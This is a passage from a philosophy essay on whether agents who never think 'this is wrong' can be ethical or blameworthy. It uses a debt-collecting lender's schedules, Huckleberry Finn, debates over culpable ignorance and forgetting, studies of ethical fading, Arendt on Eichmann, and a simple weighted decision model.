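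Semler's argument does not make the lender's program a moral agent, because she still requires moral concepts. She says that toddlers are not moral agents because they lack these concepts, and cash machines and simple chatbots also fail her test. The program has no concept of distress, let alone of wrongness, and adding a distress variable would not give it one. Semler suggests that a being with a concept must be able to combine it with others in new ways. For example, a being that can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. The program could use the variable to rank a schedule lower, but not to think that a customer's child might be distressed too, or that a distressing call might sometimes be justified.

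If the program felt pain at every dawn call, but still ranked schedules by money and had no idea that anyone else could be hurt, it would not be a moral agent by Semler's standard either. The unthinking manager is a moral agent because she has all four capacities the standard requires, whether or not she used them that morning.

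## Whether a consideration must be thought of as moral

Suppose the lender also employs a manager who drops the dawn calls as soon as she pictures people answering them. She thinks "this will frighten them" but never "this is wrong". In one sense she has not considered morality, since she used no moral word or principle in deciding, but it is hard to name anything important that she left out.

Philosophers distinguish between *de dicto* and *de re* concern for doing right. Someone with de dicto concern wants to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. Someone with de re concern cares about the things that make acts right or wrong, such as another person's pain, and need not think of them in moral terms. The considerate manager's concern is de re. A colleague who feels nothing for the customers but drops the calls because an ethics course convinced him that the calls were wrong has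 de dicto concern. Philosophers disagree about which deserves more credit.

### Huckleberry Finn

The usual test case comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in and meets two slave hunters, who ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says "white". He goes back to the raft convinced that he has done wrong.

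Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, points out that Huck has arguments for following his conscience and giving Jim up, but none for protecting him. When Jim calls him his only friend, Huck loses his eagerness to tell and paddles more slowly, without reflecting on what friends owe each other. When Jim then praises him for keeping his promise, Huck feels sick. Bennett concludes that sympathy, which he takes to be a feeling and not a judgement about what one ought to do, has overridden a bad morality.

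Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) and an earlier article. *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (Clarke 2020) reports her view that Huck keeps noticing things on the journey that suggest Jim is a person like him, although he never draws that conclusion. On this view, when Huck lies to the slave hunters he is responding to Jim's being a person, which is what makes the lie right, so he deserves praise for it. He takes account of the most important fact in the situation without having words for it. It would be odd to say he had taken anything into account if sympathy had merely pushed him about, as seasickness might.

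Other philosophers think that Huck deserves praise only if he thought of helping Jim as the moral thing to do. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) reports, and disagrees with, James Montmarquet's view that Huck is not praiseworthy, since he did not believe that he should help Jim.

Moral beliefs are not enough to make someone good. Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who described the murder of the Jews as a heavy burden he had to bear, and praised his men for going through with it while remaining "decent fellows". Himmler had sympathies too, but thought it his duty to overcome them. He thought about duty a great deal and was far worse than Huck, who soon decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest, because doing right is troublesome and he feels bad either way.

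This makes Huck very nearly an agent who never considers morality. Bennett expects him to do well on the whole, because the morality he rejects is cruel and his sympathies are broad. But Bennett thinks principles are still worth having, since a person can rely on them when his sympathies fail.

Clarke points to the last part of the novel, where Huck's sympathies fail. Jim is locked in a cabin, and Huck could easily free him but goes along with Tom Sawyer's plan to stage an escape like those in adventure stories. For three weeks the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck says that nothing could have worked better. Even on the raft, Huck feels sorry for the stranger who might lose Jim's children, whom Huck regards as the man's property, but not for the children themselves. Clarke doubts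 that Huck ever sees Jim as a person, and takes the book to show how much people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad assumptions.

Arpaly's argument requires only that a boy who sees Jim as a person is possible, so it would still hold if Twain's Huck were not such a boy. The novel's last chapters are stronger evidence against the hope that someone with good responses can safely leave them unexamined than against her argument.

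### One thought too many

In a 1976 essay, Bernard Williams gave a famous example of a moral thought that makes an agent look worse. A man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. She might hope that the thought that she is his wife would be enough to move him. If he is also moved by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he has had, in Williams's phrase, "one thought too many".

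A defender of moral theory can answer that the man need not think about whether the rescue is permissible while he is saving her. It may be enough that he would have held back if saving her had meant, say, pushing a third person under the water. His concern for what is permissible would then limit what he does without being his motive for doing it. This seems a good answer, but a defender who gives it concedes that a person can act well without thinking about morality at the time.

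Michael Smith made a related charge in *The Moral Problem* (1994), as part of an argument about whether moral judgements motivate people by themselves.

1. When a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motives change too. If an argument convinces her that she ought to vote for the other party, she will normally come to want to.
2. If moral judgements do not motivate by themselves, the new motive must come from a standing desire to do whatever is right, together with her new belief about what that is.
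3. Her concern for justice, or for her family and friends, would then derive from her desire to do right.
4. But good people care about these things directly. Smith says that to care only about doing what one believes to be right, de dicto, is a "fetish or moral vice".
5. So moral judgements must be able to motivate good people without the help of such a desire.

The third step is too quick, because a woman may love her children directly and also want to do right by them, whatever that requires. On most days the second desire makes no difference to what she does. It matters when she is exhausted and doesn't feel much love for anyone, or when she suspects that what she has always done for them is a mistake and wants to find out. Bennett finds a similar use for principles. Smith's charge does seem right about someone who has only the de dicto desire, and who would drop his friends without regret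 if a clever argument convinced him that he should.

In articles from the late 1970s, John McDowell described how a situation looks to a fully virtuous person. Suppose a nurse, alone with a sedated patient, notices a hundred pounds in his bedside drawer. A less virtuous nurse might feel tempted, weigh the money against honesty and decide for honesty. On McDowell's account, a fully virtuous nurse has nothing to weigh, because her view of the situation "silences" the considerations in favour of taking the money, so that they give her no reason at all to take it. She need not tell herself that stealing is wrong, because she has no temptation to resist.

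This is plausible about theft, but less so when doing right requires a serious sacrifice. An engineer who loses her job for refusing to falsify a safety test surely had a reason to want to keep the job, and she is no worse for having felt the weight of that reason.

### Options that never come up

Sometimes a person doesn't even think of the option. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* describes vegans who don't think of eating animal products when they decide what to eat, so they aren't rejecting those products. The paper connects this with Iris Murdoch's remark that "I can only choose within the world I can see".

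*Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (Phillips and Cushman, 2017) reports three studies of whether people ordinarily treat immoral acts as impossible. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether it was possible for that person to do various things. The 144 items included ordinary solutions (take a taxi), physically impossible ones (levitate to the airport), immoral ones (hijack a car) and irrational ones (trade the car for a ride). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while the others had time to reflect.

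People called immoral actions impossible much more often under time pressure, which made no real difference to their judgements about ordinary actions. In TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, Phillips writes that people rarely called immoral or irrational actions impossible after reflection, but did so almost 40% of the time when hurried. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) gives different figures for immoral actions: a quarter after reflection and as many as half under pressure. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*.

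A follow-up, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, looked at moral verdicts made in a hurry. In one of its 12 stories, Emily is about to serve a birthday cake to a class when she finds that it contains nuts, and one child is allergic. She could serve ice cream, lie that the cake is nut-free, or zap the nuts out of it. The researchers recruited 584 people to give one of five verdicts on 240 such actions, such as whether the action was morally acceptable or the person should do it. For the immoral actions, the average correlation between the verdicts was 0.83 when people answered quickly and only 0.23 when they answered slowly. People in a hurry were also more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions were not permissible.

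People seem to start with a general "no" that covers wrong, silly and impossible actions, and to tell these apart only when they have time. If so, someone can rule out hijacking a car without separately thinking that it would be wrong.

The evidence for this is indirect, however. The studies presented each action to participants, so they did not measure whether participants would have thought of it unprompted. Also, someone with a second and a half to answer may say "impossible" and mean only "out of the question". Psychologists have a similar worry about young children, who tend to say that stealing is impossible and would take magic. *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality* gives reasons to doubt that children mean such answers literally.

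*How we know what not to think*, a wider review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), concludes that the actions people consider by default are those that are both likely and generally valuable. This habit is useful, but while it keeps the stranded traveller from thinking of hijacking a car, it can just as easily keep the unthinking manager from thinking of the customers' interests. Neither thinks about wrongness, so we can't tell a decent agent from a careless one by the absence of that thought.

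### Doing right by accident

Kant would deny the considerate manager full credit. In the *Groundwork* (1785) he describes sympathetic people who take "an inner gratification in spreading joy around them". Talbert compares them with Nelkin's man who merely enjoys other people's pleasure. He notes that for Kant their acts are amiable but have no moral worth, because they aren't done from duty. Part of Kant's reason is that sympathy leads to the right act only when circumstances are favourable. In Bennett's example, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted on her sympathy alone, she would keep him.

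Two philosophers have recently developed the worry about luck without relying on the rest of Kant's theory. Paulina Sliwa argues in "Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge" (2016) that a right act has moral worth only if the agent wants to do what is right and knows that the act is right. Zoë Johnson King argues in "Accidentally Doing the Right Thing" (2020) that people who act on the features that make an act right, without being moved by its rightness, do the right thing only by accident.

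The considerate manager meant to spare the customers distress but didn't mean to do the right thing, even though sparing them distress was what made the gentler schedule right. Similarly, suppose a cook adds lemon juice to her strawberries because she likes the taste. She adds the juice deliberately, and it helps the jam to set, but she doesn't set the jam on purpose.

Arpaly's side can reply that the cook doesn't care whether the jam sets, whereas the manager does care about the customers, and that caring about them is most of what morality requires of her here. She might still go wrong in other cases. Suppose a customer will lose her home unless she replies to a court letter, and the manager puts off telling her about it to avoid upsetting her. It would help if the manager asked herself what she ought to do, but a fuller de re concern, for the customer's home as well as her feelings, would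 help just as much.

De dicto concern, the desire to do right, can also go wrong, as Himmler's case shows. On Sliwa's theory, he deserves no credit because he did not know what was right. But if knowledge is also required, the desire alone does not protect people from error. Sliwa and Johnson King seem to have shown that de dicto concern is worth having, and perhaps that Huck deserves less praise than someone who helped Jim knowing that it was right. This is far from showing that Huck did anything blameworthy. Kant does not blame people who help out of sympathy either.

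The best agents as well as the worst can lack the thought "this is wrong", so its absence alone doesn't show whether an agent is ethical. Even Semler, who requires moral agents to have moral concepts, counts pain and equality as candidates alongside wrongness. The disputed agents are those that pain doesn't influence, however they think of it, except as a means to something else. The question is whether we can call an agent unethical when it doesn't respond to what makes acts wrong.

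### An agent that counts complaints

It isn't always obvious whether an agent responds to those things or to something that usually accompanies them. Suppose the lender's designers want the program to be gentler. They can't measure distress, so they deduct £200 from a schedule's score for every complaint it is likely to produce. The program chooses between two schedules while the complaints form is on the lender's home page. It then chooses between them again after someone moves the form to a page that few customers find, which cuts complaints by three-quarters.

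| Schedule | Money recovered | Complaints | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime calls, form easy to find | £100,000 | 20 | £96,000 |
| Dawn calls, form easy to find | £130,000 | 200 | £90,000 |
| Daytime calls, form hard to find | £100,000 | 5 | £99,000 |
| Dawn calls, form hard to find | £130,000 | 50 | £120,000 |

At first the program chooses daytime calls, just as the considerate manager would. Once the form has moved, it chooses dawn calls, although they upset people as much as before. The program was responding to complaints, which are not what makes the calls wrong, so customers who were too frightened to complain never affected its choice.

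Relying on a stand-in can't be the whole problem, because everyone does it. Even the considerate manager can't observe anyone's distress directly, and has to go by complaints, tone of voice or her own memory of being in debt. But she treats complaints as evidence of distress. If she learned that the form had moved, she would stop trusting the count and perhaps ring a few customers to ask how they were. A manager who cared only about the count would be pleased that it had fallen. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, one has to look at a case where the stand-in and the harm don't change together, and see which of them the agent responds to.

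A better program might pass some versions of this test. Its designers could make it estimate distress from several signs, including missed calls and how soon people hang up, and give less weight to complaints when the form is hard to find. It would then track distress through some changes that made the simpler program fail. Véliz would say that distress still doesn't matter to it, and Semler that it still lacks the concept. But it would be harder to say that the harm had no influence on what it did, and it isn't obvious how many signs a program must use before it is responding to distress itself rather than to a proxy.

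Huck does not clearly pass the same test. On the raft, he could have been responding to Jim's humanity, or to Jim's company, his gratitude and his calling Huck his best friend. At the cabin, Tom Sawyer had a more exciting plan, and Huck helped him torment Jim, who was no less a person than before. Huck may have recognised Jim's humanity and then lost sight of it, or, as Clarke's reading suggests, he may have been responding all along to something that only accompanied it.

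## Blame for what never came to mind

The program that counted complaints at least responded to something connected with distress. The unthinking manager knows that early calls upset people, but she never thought of it when she chose the schedule. People usually excuse this sort of harm by saying "I didn't know", but a person can fail to know, or fail to think, in at least three ways.

- She may not know a fact. A fault in the software moves every call two hours earlier, and the manager believes that the first ones go out at nine.
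- She may know the fact but not know that it matters morally. She believes that people who don't pay have lost any claim to be left in peace.
- She may know both things and not think of them. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, because she holds it without having it in mind. A belief she has in mind is occurrent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a dispute about whether dispositional beliefs, which a person holds without thinking about them, are enough for blame. Michael Zimmerman thinks they aren't, because nobody can act on or against a belief without having it in mind. His critics reply that someone may go to the park partly because she believes it is a nice place, even if she is thinking only that she needs a break. They add that if only beliefs in mind counted, people could escape blame by avoiding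 thinking about whether they were doing wrong.

The park example shows that a belief can guide someone who isn't thinking about it. It doesn't settle the unthinking manager's case, because her belief about early calls didn't influence what she did. If she is to blame, it must be because that belief should have influenced her.

### Rosen's regress

Gideon Rosen, in "Skepticism about Moral Responsibility" (2004), argues that people are to blame for far fewer wrongs than we suppose. He doesn't deny that the acts are wrong: Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, had already kept that question apart from blame. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, reconstructs the argument, which is roughly this:

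1. A person is to blame for a wrong act either directly, or because she is to blame for something earlier that led to it.
2. She is directly to blame only if she knew, when she acted, that on balance she should not do it.
3. If she didn't know, she is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
4. People can't simply decide what to believe. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure to do something, such as asking a question or reading a file, and she is to blame for that failure.
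5. The same test applies to the earlier failure. Either she knew that she ought to ask or read, or she was ignorant of that too, and we have to look further back.
6. So blame always depends on a moment, now or in the past, when she acted against her own better judgement. If there was no such moment, she is not to blame.

Akrasia is the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement. Tracing means basing blame for an act on an earlier choice that led to the agent's ignorance.

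Rosen's example is a surgeon who orders a transfusion of the wrong type of blood because she forgot to double-check the patient's chart. She knows that surgeons should always check, but it didn't occur to her this time. Rosen thinks she is blameless if she has never forgotten before. FitzPatrick describes a different doctor, who often forgets such things and knows that she should have someone back her up, but is too embarrassed to arrange it. She is to blame for not arranging it, and therefore for the transfusion.

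Suppose the unthinking manager had received a file of complaints in March and never opened it. If she knew that she ought to read it and put it off, Rosen can blame her for the schedule. But if she took it for a routine attachment, he has to ask whether she was to blame for that mistake, and he may go back through her whole career without finding a moment when she knew better.

Rosen adds that other people's minds, and even our own, are too hard to read for us ever to be sure that someone acted akratically (against their own judgement), so we should suspend judgement about blame altogether. FitzPatrick has a good reply. He knows perfectly well, while eating his third bowl of ice cream that week, that he shouldn't be. People also admit to such failings, feel ashamed at the time and try to hide them. But his reply doesn't challenge the six steps, which would still excuse many people who never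 acted against their own judgement.

Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, questions the third step. That step draws its appeal from cases like that of Anne, who puts cyanide in Bill's coffee in the blameless belief that it is sugar. Alice also puts cyanide in someone's coffee, but she thinks it equally likely to be sugar or cyanide. She doesn't know that it is cyanide either, yet she is obviously to blame, however she came to be unsure. Harman, developing an objection of Alexander Guerrero's, concludes that if anything excuses Anne, it is her false belief and not mere ignorance. A doctor who forgets to check a chart doesn't falsely believe that charts don't need checking, and the unthinking manager doesn't falsely believe that people like being woken up by a lender.

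Rosen could reply that Alice is to blame because, unlike the doctor and the manager, she had the danger in mind. Harman's argument doesn't rule that out. She claims only that Anne's innocence gives us no reason to excuse people who forget, so we need some other way to decide whether they are to blame.

### What someone could have been expected to know

FitzPatrick's main reply to Rosen concerns Mr Potter, the banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter ruins poor families and considers this aggressive but permissible business. He knows what will happen to them, so his ignorance is moral rather than factual. FitzPatrick agrees with Rosen that Potter is to blame for what he does only if he is to blame for this ignorance, but he denies that akrasia is needed. He thinks it is enough that Potter could reasonably have been expected, given his abilities and opportunities, to do something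 that would have corrected his ignorance, and that he failed to do it because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or lack of curiosity.

Potter has had plenty of opportunity to question his moral views. He has lived for years in the same town as the decent Bailey family, and he dismisses what they stand for as socialism. He also knows how to examine an opinion. He would never trust an interest rate forecast from a single group of analysts with a stake in the answer, but he takes his moral views from just such a group.

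Levy replied in 2009 that this is still too much to expect of Potter. In Levy's view, we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from the reasons they think they have. Potter thinks the objections to his conduct are silly, so he sees no reason to consider them. He is arrogant, but he doesn't regard it as arrogance, so he sees nothing to correct. Levy (2016), in *Culpable Ignorance*, still holds that people are to blame for ignorance only if they passed up a chance to learn while judging that they ought to take it.

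Levy's reply works for someone who has never learned that opinions need checking, and FitzPatrick admits that such a person might be excused. It is less convincing about Potter, who could work out how he ought to treat a moral opinion from what he already accepts about treating a forecast. Levy seems to require that Potter has already drawn this conclusion. But if failing to draw an obvious conclusion excused us from drawing it, nobody could ever expect us to work anything out.

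Under FitzPatrick's test, the unthinking manager is to blame only if she could reasonably have opened the file and a vice explains why she didn't. She could easily have opened it. If she didn't because she never takes an interest in anyone below her on the organisation chart, she is to blame. If she was merely having a bad week, she may not be, because there may be no vice behind the failure.

Harman's objection to FitzPatrick is the opposite of Levy's. FitzPatrick assumes that people with mistaken views about something like business ethics must have formed them carelessly, because the questions aren't especially hard. Harman finds this implausible. She describes a businessman whose brother calls his practices ruthless. This bothers him, so he talks it over at length with his brother and others, and concludes that the economy does best when companies maximise their profits. He has formed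 his view responsibly but is still wrong. FitzPatrick's test would excuse him, but Harman thinks he is to blame.

Harman proposes that we are morally obliged to believe the moral truths that bear on what we do, and that someone who fails to believe them may be showing that he cares too little about what matters. Anne is blameless because nothing she believed could justify blaming her. Harman thinks an ancient slaveholder who never heard anyone question slavery can still be blamed, because it is enough that he knows he is enslaving someone. She accepts that he was unlucky to live in circumstances that made him a worse person.

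Harman says she is setting out an alternative to Rosen's view and has not tried to prove it. Her alternative is close to attributionism, and Wallace's objection about fairness applies to it too. But it fits the case of the manager who thinks debtors have no claim to peace. She knows what the calls do to people, and many of us would blame her no matter how carefully she had thought about it.

### The forgotten birthday

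The unthinking manager, who would agree at once that the customers' distress matters, is closer to Angela Smith's example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. Both Smith and her friend felt that she owed an apology. She hadn't decided to forget, and she may never have knowingly neglected to write down the date. But Smith thinks the lapse reflected her attitude in some way, and that the need for an apology shows she was responsible for it.

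Levy points out that people can apologise to admit wrongdoing or simply to reassure someone. Someone who treads on a stranger's foot on a crowded train and says "Sorry, I lost my balance" is telling the stranger that she didn't mean to do it. She isn't admitting wrongdoing or asking for forgiveness. Levy thinks Smith's apology was of this kind unless she could reasonably have been expected to do something that would have made her more likely to remember. If she could, she should admit responsibility. Otherwise she should apologise only to reassure her friend that she still cares about her.

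Levy supports this with a detail from Smith's own account. People who apologise for forgetting tend to mention how busy they have been, to show that the lapse doesn't reflect what they care about. He argues that this undermines Smith's example on her own theory, because if the pressure she was under explains why she forgot, her forgetting doesn't express her attitude to her friend, and so she wasn't responsible for it.

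Levy is right that the apology alone can't settle the matter. But the friend may not be able to tell which sort of apology she needs until she knows more. Suppose that in the same busy week Smith remembered her hair appointment, a television programme and the birthday of someone who might give her a job. "I was so busy" would then be a poor explanation, because she forgot only her friend. It would be a good explanation if she also forgot to pay her rent and missed a flight. The friend doesn't have to find a moment when Smith chose to forget in either case.

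The same comparison would help with the unthinking manager, but the attributionist's verdict would then depend on facts about her that a customer may never discover. Smith also goes further than most attributionists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Talbert and others who base blame on the quality of a person's will usually require that the person be aware of what she is doing and of its likely effects, as Talbert's two agents were.

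### Lapses without ill will

Some lapses seem blameworthy although they show no lack of concern. In George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009), Alessandra drives to pick up her children from school on a hot day with the family's dog in the van. The pickup has never taken long, so she leaves the dog inside. At the school she is drawn into a quarrel that takes hours to sort out, and she forgets about the dog. When she gets back, it is unconscious from the heat.

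Alessandra is fond of the dog, and she couldn't have predicted the quarrel. She never acted against her better judgement. If we still think she is to blame, then blame requires neither akrasia nor ill will.

Sher's explanation is that Alessandra's failure to remember fell below a standard that applied to her, and that it came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that together make her who she is. These needn't be bad traits. She may have forgotten the dog because she is a devoted mother who throws herself into defending her children. Sher therefore drops the requirement that people control what they are responsible for, and requires only that the lapse originate in the person herself.

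This explains why the lapse is hers in a way that a lapse caused by a blow on the head would not be. It is less clear why that makes her blameworthy. A person's poor sense of direction is also part of her make-up, and nobody resents her for getting lost. Sher can answer that no standard requires people to have a good sense of direction, but then blame depends mostly on the standard, and we need to know when it is fair to hold someone to it.

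In *Omissions* (2014), Randolph Clarke (not the Clarke who wrote about Huck Finn) discusses someone who promises to pick something up from the shop on the way home and forgets. She is able to remember things, notice what is relevant and think of a task at the right time. If nothing serious prevented her from using these abilities, her failure to think of the errand was substandard, and she may be to blame for breaking the promise. Courts treat negligence in a similar way. Clarke argues in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission* that she can be to blame for the wrong she did out of ignorance even if she isn't to blame for the ignorance. If so, Rosen's third step is false and there is no need to look for an earlier wrong.

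Clarke's critics doubt that an unused ability gives a person enough control. Nobody can remember something by deciding to, because she would already need to have it in mind to make that decision. Harman thinks this is just how remembering and realising work. She imagines someone who smells gas during a blackout and lights a match to see her way out. No step she could have taken would have guaranteed that she thought of an explosion, but she was capable of thinking of it, and she may well be to blame.

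In *Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions*, Dana Nelkin and Sam Rickless reject both Rosen's scepticism and the attributionist account, and defend a new form of tracing. In their view, Alessandra need not have acted against her better judgement earlier to be blameworthy. It may be enough that she was aware of doing something that might make her forget. This is plausible for a dog in a hot van, because most people who leave one there have some sense that they should be quick. It is harder to apply to the unthinking manager, who had no sense of any risk when she opened the recovery figures.

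All of these philosophers rely on our readiness to blame people who forget, though Levy and Talbert suspect that it misleads us. They suggest that we see a bad result, assume that the person didn't care, and blame her for that. If the quarrel at the school had ended ten minutes sooner and the dog had been fine, few people would have thought about Alessandra. But Samuel Murray and colleagues (2019) found that people's judgements in forgetting cases depend mainly on whether the person had an adequate opportunity to remember, and less on how much she seemed to care. This is roughly what Clarke's theory predicts, and it shows that ordinary people think as he does, though they could still be wrong.

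If Clarke is right, the unthinking manager is probably to blame. She was once in debt herself, she could have read the complaints, and thinking about the people she calls is part of her job.

### How the ethical side drops out of view

Psychologists who study organisations have asked how often people make decisions this way. In a 2008 review of research on ethical decision-making, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kristin Smith-Crowe separated how a person decides from how ethical the decision turns out to be. They call decision-making moral when the person is aware that the decision has an ethical side, and amoral when she is not. Either kind can produce an ethical or an unethical decision, which gives four combinations.

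| | Ethical outcome | Unethical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moral decision-making | Intended ethical decision | Intended unethical decision |
| Amoral decision-making | Unintended ethical decision | Unintended unethical decision |

The unthinking manager's schedule belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. A manager who dropped the dawn calls because afternoon staff are cheaper would have made an unintended ethical decision. The classification is useful because it allows for bad decisions made without weighing right against wrong. But it doesn't easily fit a manager who thinks "this will frighten them" and never "this is wrong". If she counts as unaware of the ethics, she is grouped with the manager who was saving money on staff, even though she was responding to what made the calls wrong.

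In a 2004 paper, Tenbrunsel and David Messick described how people can make unethical decisions without intending to. In what they called ethical fading, the moral aspects of a decision fade from view while its other aspects stay clear. They thought self-deception was largely responsible, helped by euphemisms and by habits that get worse in small steps. If a lender talks about "contact intensity" and adds one early call each quarter, its staff may never have to ask whether to harass people. In a 1999 study, Tenbrunsel and Messick had people play manufacturers who had agreed to cut pollution. When the penalty for breaking the agreement was weak, people tended to see the choice as a business decision, and they cooperated less than when there was no penalty.

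An older experiment suggests how easily people can miss what is in front of them. John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. The experimenters told some students they were late, some they were just on time and some they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help: 5 of the 8 with time to spare, 10 of the 22 who were on time and 1 of the 10 who were late. The subject of the talk made no significant difference.

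Based on what some of the students told them afterwards, Darley and Batson thought those students had not seen the man's condition as calling for an ethical decision. Others arrived looking anxious, as if they had noticed that he might need help and had felt torn. Both groups had behaved the same way in the alley. The late group had only ten students, so the exact proportions mean little, but the effect of hurry was large.

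The experiment makes it harder to treat a single lapse as a sign of bad character, since hurrying was enough to cause one in people training for the ministry. Those who walked past may still deserve blame, because being late for a short talk is a weak excuse for leaving a sick man in a doorway, and most of them could have noticed him properly if they had looked. Ethical fading is different because people who deceive themselves are partly responsible for what they fail to see, and someone who deliberately avoids finding out is more responsible.

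### Arendt on Eichmann

Hannah Arendt made the most famous case that great evil can come from not thinking. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. She wrote that he had no motives beyond eagerness to advance his career, and that he "never realized what he was doing". She put this down to thoughtlessness, which she distinguished from stupidity. He spoke in clichés and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view.

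Arendt called Eichmann thoughtless, but she did not mean that he was ignorant of where the trains were going or what happened there. She also did not think his thoughtlessness excused him, and she agreed that he should hang. If she described him correctly, he is a serious problem for Rosen, who could not blame Eichmann for anything without finding a moment when he acted against his own better judgement. Eichmann would also have much less excuse than the unthinking manager, whose lapse lasted a morning, because he went on for years with the evidence in front of him.

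Many historians think Arendt misjudged Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth, in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), drew on notes he wrote and conversations he recorded while hiding in Argentina. In 1957 he talked at length to a group around Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. He presented himself to them as a committed enemy of the Jews and regretted that the Nazis had not killed all of them. Stangneth concludes that the dull official Arendt watched in court was a part he played to save his life.

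Eichmann may have exaggerated in Argentina too, to impress other Nazis. But he had much less reason to lie there than in Jerusalem, and what he said fits the energy he had put into the work. Arendt's defenders can answer that a fanatic may be thoughtless in her sense, since he can repeat his movement's slogans for years without ever imagining what it is like to be its victim. That may well be true of Eichmann, and it would defend her idea of thoughtlessness, but not her claim that he had no motive beyond his career.

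Her mistake, if it was one, is easy to make about less terrible people. If a tribunal asked a malicious manager about the dawn calls, the manager would have good reason to say she had only been looking at the recovery figures.

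## Malice, indifference and omission compared

A manager who says she was only looking at the recovery figures is claiming that the customers' distress played no part in her choice. A simple decision rule makes the claim precise. Suppose each plan recovers *R* thousand pounds and causes *H* units of distress, on a scale chosen by the lender. She picks the plan with the highest *R* − *wH*, where *w* is the weight she gives to distress. If *w* is 2, she would give up £2,000 to spare the customers one unit of distress.

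- Concern: *w* is above zero, so distress counts against a plan.
- Indifference: the agent knows *H*, but *w* is zero.
- Malice: *w* is below zero, so distress counts in a plan's favour.
- Omission: the agent has no *H* and simply picks the highest *R*.

Suppose the lender has three plans.

| Plan | *R* | *H* | Omission or indifference | Concern (*w* = 2) | Malice (*w* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
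| A | 100 | 10 | **100** | 80 | 110 |
| B | 90 | 2 | 90 | **86** | 92 |
| C | 85 | 30 | 85 | 25 | **115** |

The concerned agent chooses B and gives up £10,000 to spare the customers 8 units of distress. The malicious agent chooses C and gives up £15,000 to cause 20 more units of distress than plan A would. The other two choose A. An indifferent agent never pays either to hurt anyone or to avoid hurting them.

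However, a single choice reveals little about the agent's weight *w*. Moving from A to C costs 15 and adds 20 units of distress, so only an agent whose *w* is below −0.75 would do it. Moving from A to B costs 10 and removes 8 units, so only an agent whose *w* is above 1.25 would do it. Everyone in between chooses A, including a mildly spiteful manager and one who cares a little about the customers. The malicious manager could therefore have chosen the same schedule as the other deciders. One could distinguish them by offering each a plan that recovers as much as A with half the distress. The concerned manager would accept it, the spiteful one would refuse, and the indifferent one would have no preference.

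The rule is also cruder than the attitudes it represents. A judge who thinks a fraudster deserves to suffer gives that suffering a positive value, but isn't necessarily malicious. If the lender's programmers set *w* to −1, the program would choose plan C, but like Watson's Psychlops, it couldn't endorse the customers' distress. A negative weight is evidence of malice, but malice may involve more than that.

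### How omission differs from indifference

Omission and indifference lead to the same plan in the table, but the agents differ in what they register. If an auditor asked how much distress plan A would cause, the indifferent manager could say "10", whereas the program would have no answer. The unthinking manager could work out an answer. Her weight on distress may have been 2 all along, in which case a reminder would have been enough to make her choose plan B.

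A reminder would not change the indifferent manager, who already has the information but would have to start caring about it. Somebody would have to give the program both a measure of distress and a weight for that measure.

The indifferent manager and the program can also choose differently once harm costs money. Suppose a regulator announces a fine of £2,000 for every unit of distress. The indifferent manager subtracts the expected fines, gets 80 for plan A, 86 for B and 25 for C, and switches to B. Her scores now match the concerned manager's, though she is considering only the fines. The program keeps choosing A, at least until the fines begin to appear in its recovery figures.

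It can be hard to tell which description fits an actual person. In *On Blaming and Punishing Psychopaths*, Godman and Jefferson (2017) discuss Levy's suggestion that some psychopaths can't properly imagine themselves in the past and future, and therefore don't grasp what it is to be a person with plans. If he is right, they fail to register the harm of interfering with someone's plans. Godman and Jefferson reply that Levy would have to show that they also fail to register this harm when they suffer it themselves. A psychopath who resents someone for wrecking his plans seems to have the concept and should be able to see that the same thing can happen to others, so he would be indifferent to the harm rather than unable to recognize it. They allow that Levy's argument may fit extreme cases, such as very impulsive people who disregard their own futures too.

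### Harm as a means

Suppose the lender discovers that frightened customers pay sooner, so that plan C recovers 120 instead of 85. Now the indifferent manager chooses C as well. She still gives distress no weight for its own sake, but she chooses the plan because distress makes customers pay sooner. Does she intend the distress?

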